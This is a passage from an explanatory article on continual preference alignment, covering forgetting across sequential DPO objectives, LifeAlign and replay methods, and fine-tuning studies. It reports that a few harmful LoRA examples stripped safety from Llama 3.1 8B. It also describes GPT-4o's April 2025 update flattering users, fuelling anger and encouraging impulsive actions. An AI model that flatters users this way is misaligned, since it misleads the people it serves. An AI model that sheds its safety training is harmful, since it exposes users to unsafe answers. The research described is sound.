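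The last two columns are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to replace the old objective. In six training orders, the model learned the second preference less well than when trained on it alone, by up to 8.6 percentage points. Using the old model as the reference keeps the old model's reward in the new objective, which may explain some of the difference. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test the same starting weights with the original reference, so the starting weights could also be the cause.

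Individual pairs changed in ways that the averages don't show. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the margin improved for 39% of the helpfulness pairs and fell for most of the rest. It fell most for the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

The team also checked whether the two objectives pushed the weights in opposite directions. The gradients were almost perpendicular in every case, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. This rules out strong opposition but shows little else, because unrelated directions among millions of parameters are nearly always close to perpendicular. All the preference scores come from the probabilities of fixed responses, so they don't measure the quality of what the models would write.

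### Methods for keeping earlier preferences

If a new objective adds to the old ones, a developer wants to prevent this forgetting. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part method to do so.

First, training on each new task also includes examples saved from earlier tasks. Second, the method changes the DPO loss so that pairs the model already ranks well have less influence. If m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, the loss is

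−(1 − σ(m))² · log σ(m)

The squared factor is 0.78 when the model ranks a pair wrongly by 2, 0.25 when it scores both responses equally, and 0.014 when it ranks the pair correctly by 2. Third, after training on a task, the program removes the weakest components of the weight update because they are probably noise. It then halves the part of the remaining update that lies along the directions of earlier updates and adds the result to the model.

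Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in turn, covering instruction following, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. The methods they compared included CPPO, an earlier method for continuing RLHF with PPO that adjusts how much each training sample counts. The table shows scores from a language model judge. Backward transfer is the change in a task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the whole sequence, averaged over the earlier tasks.

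| Method | Backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 46.1 |
| Replay of saved examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| L2P, which learns prompts instead of changing the model's weights | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks at once | – | 57.0 |

L2P forgot nothing but had the lowest final score, so a model can score well on backward transfer because it learned little to begin with. Most of LifeAlign's advantage came from editing the weight updates. Backward transfer was −0.01 when this step was used with the ordinary DPO loss, compared with −4.5 when LifeAlign's new loss was used without it.

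The CPPO result comes from a version that Li and colleagues built. CPPO's original tests used two parts of one dataset of Reddit summaries, a much narrower change than six different tasks. Training on all six tasks together did about as well as LifeAlign, so a developer who still has all the old data can get a similar result by pooling it, though every new task then needs a longer training run.

Training for an unrelated skill can also disturb earlier preferences. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on mathematics or programming and tested them for safety, truthfulness, bias and other behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while GRPO with automatically checked answers changed them by 1.5. For two of the models, adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning reduced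 the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the largest coefficient, but it also made improvements smaller.

All these protections make it harder to correct an old preference that is wrong. If a company drops a rule, replaying old examples teaches the rule again, and halving the overlap with earlier updates may weaken the correction. Chen and colleagues note that continual alignment has to reweight competing preferences, because not everything a model learned earlier remains equally useful. The developer therefore has to sort the old data, as TRACE does, before protecting what the model learned from it.

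### Reversing earlier training

Further training doesn't reliably undo what earlier training did. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four safety-trained chat models to answer harmful questions, then tried to restore the safety of two of them. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions, with three other models voting on whether each answer was safe. Fine-tuning with LoRA on only 13 examples was enough to seriously weaken Llama 3.1 8B's safety.

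Of the six methods tested, DPO was generally the best at restoring safety, but it noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answers with a preference loss and needs no reference model, was the best at removing safety. Gemma 2 9B resisted most of the harmful training, but additional safety training with LoRA or ORPO then made it less safe.

Zhang and colleagues also alternated harmful training and safety training on Llama for five rounds, using ORPO for both. Each kind of training gradually became less effective, and the model's general ability declined modestly. Repeating an earlier objective therefore didn't return the model to its earlier state. These experiments involved deliberate attacks, which are more extreme than most policy changes, and none of them used PPO.

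### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar problem after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its other reward models, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* adds that the existing reward signals had been keeping sycophancy in check. The older reward models could therefore remain accurate and still lose their effect, because their influence on the policy depends on their share of the total reward.

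OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release didn't detect the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but their instructions were to judge tone and style. Users in trials rated the new version favourably. Such trials measure much the same immediate reactions as the thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault in the reward based on those ratings.

OpenAI might have spotted the risk before training by measuring the covariance between flattery and the change in reward. This would have meant scoring a sample of answers for sycophancy, then checking whether the new mixture raised the reward more for the more flattering answers to each prompt. But someone would have had to suspect sycophancy first, and OpenAI would have needed a model to predict the ratings for new answers.

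OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April. The next day, free users already had the older model and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI could act this quickly because it had kept the old weights and didn't need to train the flattery out of the new ones. Restoring the old weights also removed any improvements from the update, and recovering them without the flattery would take another training run with a different mixture of rewards.
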